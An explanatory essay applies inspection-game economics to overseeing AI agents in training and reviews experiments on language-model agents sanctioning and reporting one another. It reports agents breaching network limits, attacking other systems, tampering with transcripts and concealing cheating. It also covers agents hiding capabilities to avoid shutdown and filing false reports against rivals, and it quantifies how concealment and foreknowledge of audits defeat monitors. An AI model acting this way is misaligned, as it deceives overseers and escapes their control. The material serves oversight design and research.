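In 1968 the economist Gary Becker treated crime as a choice that people make by comparing what they stand to gain with what they expect to lose. On this view, an offence doesn't pay if

probability of detection × sanction > gain

If someone gains 10 units by breaking a rule and inspectors catch one offender in twenty, the sanction has to be more than 200 units to deter the violation. If inspectors catch only one in two hundred, it has to be more than 2,000. Raising a sanction usually costs less than inspecting more often, so an authority can save money by inspecting rarely and punishing severely.

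Becker's condition also applies to an AI agent in training. With a gain of 1 and an allowance for wrong flags, it gives the penalty needed for a model that can't solve a problem honestly, *p* > 1 ÷ (*c* − *f*). But both formulas treat the chance of detection as fixed. In practice, overseers may inspect less when fines are high, and agents may try to avoid being caught.

### Overseers who decide when to inspect

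In the inspection game, an overseer decides whether to inspect while an agent decides whether to break the rules. Suppose the overseer loses 1 unit for each inspection and gains 10 for each violation it catches. The agent gains 1 unit from a violation but loses 4 if the overseer inspects.

If the overseer always inspected, the agent would comply and the inspections would be wasted, but if it never inspected, the agent would always violate the rules. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random. The agent is indifferent between complying and violating when the overseer inspects 1 ÷ 4 = 25% of the time, and the overseer is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the agent violates the rules 1 ÷ 10 = 10% of the time.

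If the sanction doubles to 8, the overseer needs to inspect only 12.5% of the time. The violation rate stays at 10%, because it depends on what inspections cost the overseer and what a catch is worth. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that people overlook this when they treat the police like the weather, as if fines had no more effect on patrols than umbrellas have on rain. Police officers may patrol less when fines are high. His *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990) developed the argument for crime in general.

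Other theorists built models in which larger penalties do reduce crime. Tsebelis (1993) replied in *Penalty and Crime* by analysing two more versions of the game, one in which each side lacks some information about the other and one with more than two strategies. In both, changing the penalty again changed how the police behaved but not the crime rate.

The result depends on how much the inspector gains from catching a violation. If the overseer in the example also keeps a fine of 10, a catch is worth 20 and the violation rate halves to 5%. The result also depends on who chooses first. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) studies a version in which the inspector chooses first. If the sanction is 4, an overseer who announces an inspection rate of 26% and keeps to it gives every violation a negative expected payoff, so a rational agent complies. If the sanction is 8, a rate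 of 13% is enough.

A training team can make this commitment more easily than a police force can, by writing the audit rate into the program that runs the training. The program will keep auditing even if the last thousand audits found nothing. The team may still be tempted to lower the rate, because thorough audits are expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent roughly $400,000 on AI usage to investigate one incident with about 1,300 transcripts.

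An overseer may also lack the staff to follow up what its audits find. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator whose staff review violations flagged by AI. Partial investment in monitoring can produce a backlog instead of deterrence, and when reviewers are scarce, the false-positive rate matters as much as how much the monitor detects. In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, heavier punishment can narrow the range of monitoring that an inspector is willing to carry out, which may reduce deterrence.

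### Bonuses and fines in the inspection game

Bonuses for compliance should do worse than fines in this game. Suppose the overseer has to pay a bonus of 2 units whenever an inspection finds that the agent complied. Inspecting is now less attractive, and is worthwhile only if violations are more common. If *v* is the violation rate, the overseer is indifferent when

10*v* = 1 + 2 × (1 − *v*)

which gives a violation rate of 25%, up from 10%.

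*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) tested this prediction with people playing employers and workers. Workers chose high or low effort, and employers could pay to inspect them. Fines deterred low effort. According to *Bankers, beware*, a briefing on the experiment, bonuses did not make workers work harder, and employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses. The gain went to the employers, while workers earned less than they did without fines.

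Nosenzo and colleagues later got a different result in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (2016), where employers could reward or sanction workers with or without inspecting them. Rewards then worked better than sanctions. Employers who could use both relied mainly on rewards, and the outcomes were close to those with rewards alone. A likely reason is that a bonus no longer made inspections more expensive. An overseer who rewards compliance only after an audit is in a situation closer to that of the 2014 experiment.

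### Why losing the reward is not enough

The players in these games can't hide a violation from an inspector. Economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden drop that assumption in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026). An incident in July 2026 prompted their paper. AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got past their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed in unauthorised ways, but kept attacking other systems in the hope of defeating a check on their methods, which they expected but OpenAI's grader didn't make.

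Most of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another had never been solved by any OpenAI model. An agent that stopped would earn nothing. The worst sanction the agents expected was disqualification, which would also leave them with nothing, so they had no incentive to stop.

Suppose the coding agent gets a program that can't be repaired within the rules. Passing the tests earns a reward of 1 unit, cheating takes no effort or resources, and the overseer detects 80% of cheats. If detection only means losing the reward, cheating is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 units on average, and stopping is worth 0. A monitor that caught 99% of cheats would reduce the value of cheating to 0.01, still more than the value of stopping. Gans and Holden show that cheating is always better for the agent than stopping in this situation unless detection is certain.

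The overseer can change this by adding a fine to the lost reward. A fine of *F* makes cheating worth 0.2 − 0.8*F*, which is below zero if *F* is more than 0.25. The alternative is credit for stopping, a reward for honestly reporting that the task can't be done within the rules. A credit of more than 0.2 makes stopping the better choice.

Now suppose the agent can spend 0.05 units on concealment, which cuts detection from 80% to 10%. Cheating is then worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 units before any fine.

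| | Chance of detection | Value of cheating, no fine | Fine needed | Credit for stopping needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without concealment | 80% | 0.20 | more than 0.25 | more than 0.20 |
| With concealment | 10% | 0.85 | more than 8.5 | more than 0.85 |

Concealment multiplies the necessary fine by 34 and the necessary credit by a little over four. The fine grows more because the overseer collects it only when it detects cheating, whereas every agent that stops gets the credit. The overseer can also combine the two. A fine of 6.5 lowers the value of concealed cheating to 0.85 − 0.65 = 0.2, so a credit slightly above 0.2 is enough.

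### When rare audits are enough

Suppose the 80% comes from auditing 80% of episodes, with audits that always recognise an open violation but find only one concealed violation in eight. If the overseer audits less often, it can make up for this with a larger fine:

| Share of episodes audited | Fine needed if agents can't conceal | Fine needed if audits find one concealed violation in eight |
|---|---|---|
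| 80% | 0.25 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 75 |
| 1% | 99 | 759 |

This trade-off soon reaches a limit with people, because nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth and few would accept a job with such a risk. But a developer decides what an AI agent's training rewards and penalises, so it can set the fine at any level. Gans and Holden conclude that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if some evidence of a violation survives concealment, the agent can't find out beforehand whether the overseer will audit it, and the fine can exceed the lost reward.

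If the agent can erase all the evidence by giving up 0.05 units, concealed cheating is worth 0.95 units whatever the fine and however many episodes the overseer audits. A fine works only when somebody can establish that a violation occurred. If nobody can, the overseer has to preserve better evidence, make the agent give up more to conceal a violation, or reduce what it gains by cheating instead of stopping. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, suggests keeping logs outside the agent's permissions, although nobody has shown that this guarantees safe behaviour.

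Large, rare fines work better on an agent that foresees them than on one that learns by trial and error. If the overseer audits 1% of episodes and each audit has a one in eight chance of finding a concealed violation, it fines one concealed violation in 800. If 0.1% of episodes contain such a violation, the agent is fined once every 800,000 episodes on average.

GRPO would also cancel most of the effect of raising the fine, because it gives a single fined episode in a group of 16 about the same advantage whether the fine is 8.5 or 759. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a formal sanction may not change how an agent ranks its options. They add that an agent may lose nothing by hiding a violation if it uses the developer's resources to do so.

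False positives are a further problem with fines of this size. If audits wrongly find a violation in 1% of compliant episodes, a compliant agent loses an average of about 0.08 units per episode with a 1% audit rate and a fine of 759. It loses about 0.07 with an 80% audit rate and a fine of 8.5. The averages are similar, but under the rare audits the whole loss falls on one compliant episode in 10,000.

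### Agents that find out about an audit in advance

Suppose an agent can pay *r* units to learn whether the overseer will audit its episode. It cheats if the answer is no and stops if the answer is yes. If the overseer audits a share *q* of episodes, this plan is worth

(1 − *q*) × 1 − *r*

To make finding out about audits in advance unprofitable, *q* has to be more than 1 − *r*. If finding out lowers the agent's payoff by 0.3 units, the overseer has to audit more than 70% of episodes. The fine doesn't appear in the formula because the agent never cheats when it would be fined. Rare audits with severe fines, which Becker's condition seems to favour, are therefore the most vulnerable to an agent that can find out about them in advance. If the overseer chooses which episodes to audit only after the agent has acted, the agent can't find out beforehand.

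According to Gans and Holden, this condition failed in the July incident because OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance and the agents thought it was worth learning about. The other condition that failed, they say, was the size of the sanction. The agents tried to alter the evidence of the main violation, but it survived. Ozer and Nti cite an investigation in which at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts.

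*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the incident differently and considers what would happen if the overseer announced that nobody would check how agents got their answers. Agents would have no reason to attack the checking system, but the test would no longer measure what it was meant to. In the paper's model, increasing the agents' perceived risk of getting caught avoids both problems. This may be hard, since the threat of a review deterred only one AI model in Ozer and Nti's experiment.

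An overseer can also randomise how it scores the work. Suppose cheating earns 1 point from one grader and 0 from another, honest work earns 0.5 from both, and the overseer picks a grader at random. Cheating and honest work then both average 0.5, even though cheating achieves nothing. An agent trained to dislike uncertain scores will prefer honest work, but if it cheats anyway, it has more reason to hide the cheating from the stricter grader. Gans and Holden therefore advise developers to look at the work agents do rather than aim for equal average scores.

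### Why more audits can catch fewer violations

Concealment is worthwhile only if the overseer audits often enough. Go back to an agent that loses 1 unit if an audit finds its violation, can spend 0.05 units on concealment, and faces no further fine:

| Share of episodes audited | Value of open cheating | Value of concealed cheating | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5% |
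| 20% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 2.5% |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 5% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.85 | 10% |

At an audit rate of 5%, the agent doesn't conceal its violations. At 20% it does, so the overseer catches half as many violations with four times as many audits. The overseer has to audit 40% of episodes to get back to the catch rate it had at 5%.

In Gans and Holden's model, agents differ in how much they gain from a violation. More audits deter some agents, while those that still break the rules conceal more. The share of violators caught can fall even though there are fewer of them, and each one can do more harm to others if the concealment itself causes damage.

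Audit results can badly mislead an overseer about the base rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 episodes contain violations. With 50 random audits and no concealment, the overseer should find about 10 violations, or 20% of the episodes it audits. If it then increases the audits to 200 and agents start concealing, it should find about 5, or 2.5%. Violations seem to have fallen by seven-eighths, even though 200 episodes still contain them. An overseer whose policy is to switch from rewards to penalties once most agents comply could therefore switch too early.

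### How large the credit for stopping should be

Credit for stopping doesn't depend on detecting violations, so it still works when the agent can erase the evidence. But an agent can also get the credit by giving up on tasks it might have solved. If the reward is 1 for solving a task and *s* for stopping, an agent gains by stopping whenever its chance of solving the task honestly is below *s*.

If an agent's chances of success on a large number of solvable tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a credit of 0.2 for stopping leads it to abandon the hardest 20%. It would have solved few of those, so the overseer loses only 4% of the honest solutions. With the credit of 0.85 needed to deter concealed cheating, the agent abandons 85% of the tasks and the overseer loses 72% of the honest solutions. The loss is smaller if the agent would have cheated on some of the tasks it now abandons.

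Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the agent gets an impossible task. Suppose a share *m* of tasks are impossible and a violation does as much harm as *H* solved tasks do good. Suppose also that cheating is possible only on impossible tasks, and that its value to the agent varies evenly between 0 and 1 from task to task. A credit of *s* then prevents a share *s* of the violations and loses *s*² ÷ 2 solutions per solvable task. The overseer's net benefit per task is

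*m* × *s* × *H* − (1 − *m*) × *s*² ÷ 2

This is largest when

*s* = *H* × *m* ÷ (1 − *m*)

up to a maximum of 1. If a violation does as much harm as two solved tasks do good, the best credit is 0.02 when 1% of tasks are impossible, 0.22 when 10% are, and 0.5 when 20% are. The formula leaves out the cost of paying the credit and the effort an agent saves by stopping, which would make giving up still more tempting. An overseer could reduce the loss by checking some of the reports and refusing credit when the task turns out to be solvable.

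Even a small credit for declining a task can change an agent's decisions. *SYLVA* (2026) proposes a market in which AI agents take on tasks. In its simulations, an agent gains 1 unit for a pass, loses 0.6 for a failure and gains 0.08 for declining. Without the credit, an agent should decline a task if its chance of passing is below 37.5%. The credit raises that threshold to 42.5%.

In training, an agent that never stops will never receive the credit, so the overseer may first have to show it examples of stopping.

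Agents that have already broken the rules need a different incentive. Suppose an agent immediately gains 0.6 units from a violation and expects to lose 0.4 units to later penalties if it then carries on in secret. It will disclose the violation only if the fine for disclosed violations is less than 0.4. But with a fine that low, an agent can violate the rules, admit it and still gain more than 0.2 units, so no single fine will both deter the violation and encourage disclosure.

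Gans and Holden propose penalising the decision to continue. If continuing in secret has an expected cost of 0.8, a fine between 0.6 and 0.8 for a disclosed violation is large enough to deter the violation but small enough that the agent does not gain by hiding it. This works only if continuing without leaving evidence is costly for the agent. In the July incident, some agents believed they had already been disqualified, so they had nothing more to lose by continuing.

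### Penalties that select for concealment

Penalties can favour concealment even when an agent doesn't understand the audit rules. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) treats a penalty in training as a form of natural selection. Developers notice some misbehaviour and penalise each instance that a monitor detects. Training then makes the penalised behaviour rarer, and behaviour that escapes the penalty can spread in its place.

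In Hochberg's mathematical model of reinforcement learning, a penalty can restore honest effort on tasks that the system is confident it can solve. On other tasks, the penalty replaces open cheating with concealed cheating if both of these hold:

- concealment costs less than the penalty it avoids
- concealed cheating pays more than honest work

The coding agent's figures meet both conditions on many tasks. With no penalties or lost rewards, open cheating is worth 1 and there is no point in hiding it. Suppose the overseer then introduces a fine of 0.3 on top of the lost reward. Open cheating is now worth −0.04, so the fine deters it, but concealed cheating is worth 0.82. This is because concealment lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.05 but avoids an expected loss of 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91. Training will favour concealed cheating on every task that the agent has less than an 82% chance of solving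 honestly. A fine of 4 lowers that threshold to 45%.

Hochberg finds that on unsolvable tasks, where honest work earns nothing, detection must be nearly certain to deter concealment if cheating and concealment are both easy. That is more pessimistic than Gans and Holden's result about rare audits. The size of the penalty probably explains much of the difference, since a large enough fine can make up for a low chance of detection as long as that chance isn't zero.

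Hochberg's two alternatives to a penalty alone are to withdraw the reward for cheating and to reward honest reports that a task can't be solved. Neither always selects for concealment. Withdrawing the reward should work best when it doesn't depend on the monitor. If the training team repairs the checker so that edited tests no longer count, cheating earns no reward whether or not anyone notices it. But an agent can still keep the reward by hiding its cheating if the team withdraws the reward only when it detects a cheat.

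Penalties can also be too large. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) compares four types of AI that multiply at different rates. In its main example, complying costs an AI 10% of its growth, merely appearing aligned costs 15% and escaping human control costs 20%. Evaluators make mistakes 10% of the time, so they penalise 90% of the openly self-directed AIs and 10% of the compliant ones. The other two types avoid penalties altogether. If the penalty takes away a share *P* of growth, the growth rates are

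self-directed: 1 − 0.9*P*

compliant: 0.9 × (1 − 0.1*P*)

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Appears aligned | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Compliance grows fastest only when the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. Above that range, compliant AIs lose more from wrongful penalties than AIs that only appear aligned lose from the extra effort of pretending. A more accurate evaluator would raise the upper limit, and one that never penalised compliant AIs by mistake would remove it.

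### When training makes the agent harder to catch

Detection rates in these examples stay the same unless the agent spends resources on concealment. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) considers what happens if training also makes an agent better at evading its monitor. The agent earns rewards for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still increase its total reward after the penalties, training can teach the agent to treat safety rules as obstacles, when it should treat them as evidence of what its developers want.

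A fine set only slightly above Becker's threshold can stop deterring cheating after a small drop in detection. With a fine of 0.3 and a detection rate of 80%, open cheating on an impossible task is worth 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04. If the agent improves and detection falls to 75%, cheating is worth 0.25 − 0.225 = 0.025, and training starts to reinforce it. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports this kind of reversal in an experiment where deception under a fixed monitor first declined and then rose sharply.

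Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe, and that better monitors help but don't solve the problem. Separate training in good behaviour may not solve it either, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules in only one of them. Baum also finds that training can favour motivated reasoning, in which an agent talks itself into a convenient conclusion. This can happen even when nobody scores the reasoning, if the actions it leads to earn more reward.

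This argument about incentives covers what training can favour, but not how often that will happen. In the benchmark where penalties from the start of training mostly kept cheating rare, the model had little chance to practise evasion.

The three analyses make different recommendations partly because they assume different things about the agent. Gans and Holden's agent foresees a fine and works out its best response, while in Hochberg's and Baum's analyses the agent changes only as training reinforces behaviour that scored well. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) adds that if more capable systems are harder to catch, the expected sanction falls as capability grows. Credit for stopping depends less on these differences, because the overseer gives it for something the agent has an interest in reporting.

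### Checking whether a penalty worked

Hochberg, too, recommends checking the training monitor against an independent one. Suppose both monitors flagged 20% of episodes before the penalty. If the training monitor now flags 2% and the independent one still flags 15%, the system has probably learned to evade the training monitor. The comparison is informative only if the overseer knows how accurate each monitor is, and it will miss an agent that has learned to evade both.

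Hochberg also re-analysed 266 published training runs of language models. In some, a probe on the trained model's internal activations gave low scores for misbehaviour, but scoring the same outputs with a frozen copy of the model's internal representations revealed problems. Other failures showed up only in checks of the model's behaviour.

Evidence of concealment doesn't establish an agent's goals. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, an AI may hide how capable it is so that its developers let it continue. If continuing is worth 10 units and evaluators detect the concealment 60% of the time, every highly capable AI, whether its goals are good or bad, has a reason to hide its abilities when the drawbacks of hiding them total less than 4 units.

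Outsiders usually can't make any of these checks, because the developer holds the evidence. Hochberg therefore wants developers to report to an outside body on incidents, the penalties they introduced in response, and the results of independent checks.

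## AI agents that reward, penalise and report one another

An overseer of thousands of AI agents may be unable to audit each one, but the agents can often see what the others are doing. The overseer could let them reward, penalise or report one another, much as players do in public-goods experiments. This saves the overseer work only if the agents are willing to do this and choose the right targets.

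### Models that mostly reward

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models play a public-goods game based on the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people chose their own system. The study ran between January and March 2025 and used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini.

Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent first joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided among the group's members. Agents in the group with sanctions got another 20 tokens to keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and a token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target. Agents' labels changed every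 round, so they couldn't build reputations or return favours.

At these prices, punishment is a cheaper way to deter free-riding than rewards. If all seven agents are in one group, each token in the pot returns 1.6 ÷ 7 = 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, so an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20. The other six can cancel that gain by spending 1 token each on punishment, 6 in total, which takes 18 tokens from the free-rider. To match the gain with rewards, they would have to spend 16 in total.

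| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share of agents giving 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
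| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

People punished more than they rewarded, and every model did the reverse. Llama-3.3-70B contributed as much as people did, with hardly any punishment. The o1 and o3-mini models, trained to reason at length before answering, generally contributed less than the others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most models five times, but ran o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini only once.

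### A preference for rewards, or a failure to understand deterrence?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say their results raise doubts about whether the models understand deterrence. The ratio of punishments to rewards can't show whether they do, because it depends on how much free-riding there is to punish. Fehr and Gächter's human players also punished less once most of them contributed. In the experiment with models, free-riders could avoid punishment by joining the group without sanctions, and o1-mini's agents chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time.

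A shortage of targets doesn't fully explain why agents rarely punished one another, though. GPT-4o's agents kept nearly a third of their tokens out of the pot, and almost none of them punished another agent for it.

There is better evidence that models can think of penalties but avoid applying them themselves. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) let groups of six GPT-OSS-120B agents propose and vote on rules for themselves. In 30 runs across three games, the agents never proposed paying to punish one another, but in 29 runs they adopted penalties for a central authority to apply, such as a 5% deduction for contributing too little. The simulation did not carry out these deductions, so agents only read the rules and decided whether to comply.

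The figure of 30 somewhat overstates the evidence, because only the ten public-goods runs gave agents an action designed for punishing others. But the same model did arrive at peer punishment when Niranjani and colleagues used it to write rules from outside the game, then keep and revise those that scored well. The resulting rules required agents to contribute all 10 of their tokens each round and to spend a token punishing anyone who gave less. Groups with these rules contributed more than groups that wrote their own.

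Niranjani and colleagues then kept the rules and changed the game so that the pot shrank by a quarter instead of growing by half. Contributing now made the group poorer, but the rules still required it and punished anyone who held back. On the researchers' combined measure of productivity, survival and harm, these groups went from best to worst. An overseer who reuses a successful penalty should check that the behaviour it punishes is still harmful.

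Models may also understand an incentive without acting on it. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to collect 120 units in a shared pool. If they missed the target, there was a known risk that a disaster would destroy everyone's remaining units. If all players contribute an equal share of the target, each keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of 36 units when the risk is 10% and 4 units when it is 90%. Contributing is therefore better for the group only when the risk is above 50%.

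Huynh and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Four contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. When asked separately, several correctly identified which option gave the higher return at different levels of risk, but their contributions hardly changed. In another test, five programmed partners never contributed, which made the target impossible to reach. The best response was therefore to give nothing, but no model did so consistently.

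These results suggest that agents fail to punish more out of habit or preference than out of ignorance. A direct test would ask agents to predict how a free-rider will react to a fine, then compare those predictions with the agents' own behaviour. Huynh and colleagues used newer models, but they chose ones suited to running many agents at once, and their game had no sanctions. The strongest models of late 2026 might use rewards and punishments quite differently.

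### Punishment that brings no gain in cooperation

Even if agents punish, cooperation may not improve. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, play the same game that Herrmann and colleagues had used with students. Four agents played ten rounds, and in some runs they could pay 1 token to take 3 from another player.

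In the human results that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. The models' contributions fell slightly:

| Parameters | Last-round contribution, no punishment | With punishment | Change in punishment received for each extra token given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | +0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | +0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
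| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | +0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | +0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

When nobody could punish, the models' contributions didn't decline over the rounds, so there was less for punishment to correct than among people. That may explain why punishment didn't raise contributions much, but not why contributions fell with punishment.

A positive number in the last column means that agents punished high contributors more than low ones. This happened at three of the six model sizes, while agents using the largest model mainly punished low contributors. Punishing the wrong agents can't fully explain the lower contributions, since they fell most with the 3-billion-parameter model, whose agents didn't punish high contributors more than low ones.

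Revenge explains part of antisocial punishment among people, but Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. Two of the models that targeted high contributors did so from the first round, before being punished themselves.

The wording used for the punishment affected contributions a good deal. When Teo called it "points" instead of "punishment" and kept its effects the same, the 14-billion-parameter model contributed 5.9 tokens in the last round instead of 10.7. This difference is larger than the effect of allowing punishment at all. With the word "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed slightly more than it did without punishment. But harsher words didn't consistently lower contributions.

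These models are small and old by current standards, and the pattern of targeting changed with the wording. The program that read the agents' answers also recorded "no punishment" whenever it couldn't interpret an answer, so the agents may have tried to punish more often than it recorded.

### Learners with a built-in rule for punishing

Developers can build a punishment rule into an agent instead of relying on its willingness to punish. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, using small neural networks that learn by trial and error.

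Each agent first learns which of another agent's possible actions would most reduce its own rewards. It then penalises harmful actions in proportion to how harmful it judges them. In one public-goods game, an agent that contributed nothing received the full penalty, while the penalties for two different partial contributions were 79% and 70% of that.

The agent also tracks whether its penalties work. If another agent's defections did not fall in three of four past periods, it punishes that agent's next defections only 25% of the time.

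Groups of these agents learned to cooperate in a public-goods game and in four more complex games. In the public-goods game, a player who contributed 1 unit got 0.6 back, so free-riding saved 0.4. With four other players punishing, a penalty above 0.1 from each should have been enough to deter free-riding, but the agents reliably learned to cooperate only when each penalty was at least 0.3.

In a game where agents could take coins at each other's expense, identifying harmful behaviour correctly mattered far more than adjusting how often to punish it. The group's total reward fell from 24.6 to 0.01 when Tang and colleagues replaced the trained judgement of harm with an untrained one. When agents punished every defection instead of punishing less often, the total stayed at 24.6 because the others soon stopped defecting. Punishing less often helped only against opponents programmed never to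 change, where it kept the punisher from losing reward on penalties that had no effect.

This also means that the most stubborn offenders receive the fewest penalties. An agent that can plan might ignore punishment until the others stop punishing it. Because the rule makes agents punish automatically, the experiment can't show whether self-interested agents would choose to punish others when doing so leaves them worse off. Tang and colleagues leave open how their method would work alongside rewards.

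### False reports

Reporting is easier for an agent than punishing, because the platform imposes the penalty. But it also lets an agent get a rival penalised at little or no cost to itself. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulated environments:

- marketing agents wrote social media posts and competed for users' votes
- chatbots answered the same request in pairs, and users chose the better answer
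- fishing agents shared a lake whose stock recovered more slowly if they took too much

Every agent received rules adapted from real policies, such as bans on deceptive advertising. Half the agents were good, meaning that Ye and Steinhardt had trained or instructed them to behave well, and half were bad. They made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three environments. They instructed others to win at all costs, and some of these instructions also encouraged the agents to misuse reports.

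The simplest system removed any agent that another agent reported, and the removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds. In marketing and the chatbot competition, the fine-tuned bad agents filed mostly false reports, and the system removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators. Some of the bad agents reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate competitors, although nobody had trained them to misuse reports.

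In the fishing scenario, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Overfishing reduces everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent has good reason to report the offenders. A marketing agent, by contrast, benefits when any competitor disappears, whether or not that competitor follows the rules. In Fatas and Mateu's experiment, antisocial punishment similarly depended on the game.

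This protection depended on agents responding to their actual interests. When Ye and Steinhardt instructed bad agents to win at all costs, those agents filed false reports in fishing too, and most agents were gone within three rounds.

### Scoring the agents that report

Ye and Steinhardt used a very small language model to check each report before removing any agent, since a large one would be expensive to run on every report. This improved on the simplest system in almost every case, but a bad agent could keep filing false reports without being penalised. A stricter version, which they call Backfire, removed the reporter whenever the check rejected its report, but this also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes.

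Their next system, RepVote, gives each agent a reliability score based on its past reports. If *v* is the number that checks confirmed and *f* is the number they rejected, the score is

(2 + *v*) ÷ (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to the target's suspicion total, and the platform runs a check when that total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check by itself, while agents with poor records need others to report the same target.

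An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing true and false reports. EscRepVote makes this harder by giving the first false report a weight of 3, the second 6, the third 9 and so on. The score becomes

(2 + *v*) ÷ (3 + *v* + 3*f*(*f* + 1)/2)

For agents that have filed only false reports, the two systems compare as follows:

| False reports so far | RepVote score | Reports needed for a check | EscRepVote score | Reports needed for a check |
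|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.17 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.10 | 7 |

An agent that files 300 reports can include 100 false ones under RepVote, but only nine under EscRepVote, without falling below its starting score.

Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each system separated agents that broke the rules from agents that never did. Higher scores are better, and a score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns of results are for fine-tuned bad agents, and the last three are for agents explicitly instructed to abuse reports.

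| | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Marketing, told to abuse | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishing, told to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

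EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. In the best case, a scoring system caught the same share of violators as the simplest system but removed half as many compliant agents. Scores also saved money in most cases, because unreliable agents triggered fewer checks.

Backfire did best when bad agents had explicit instructions to file false reports, but it did worse than random removal in the chatbot competition with fine-tuned agents. Removing an agent whose report is rejected is usually right when deliberate false reports are common, because most rejected reports then come from bad agents. Deliberate false reports were probably rarer in the chatbot competition, so honest mistakes made up more of the rejected reports. EscRepVote is safer for an overseer who doesn't know how common deliberate false reports are, because it only reduces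 the influence of an agent that files a false report.

### When bad agents are few or many

The share of bad agents should matter for the same reason, but Ye and Steinhardt didn't test it. They kept the share at half and varied the total number of agents, from 16 to 64 in marketing and the chatbot competition, and found little change in how often agents filed false reports.

Suppose that in each round a good agent has a 1% chance of mistakenly reporting a compliant agent, and a bad agent has a 20% chance of falsely reporting one. If 50 of 100 agents were bad, they would file about 95% of the false reports. If only one were bad, it would file about 17%, so Backfire would remove about five good agents for every bad one.

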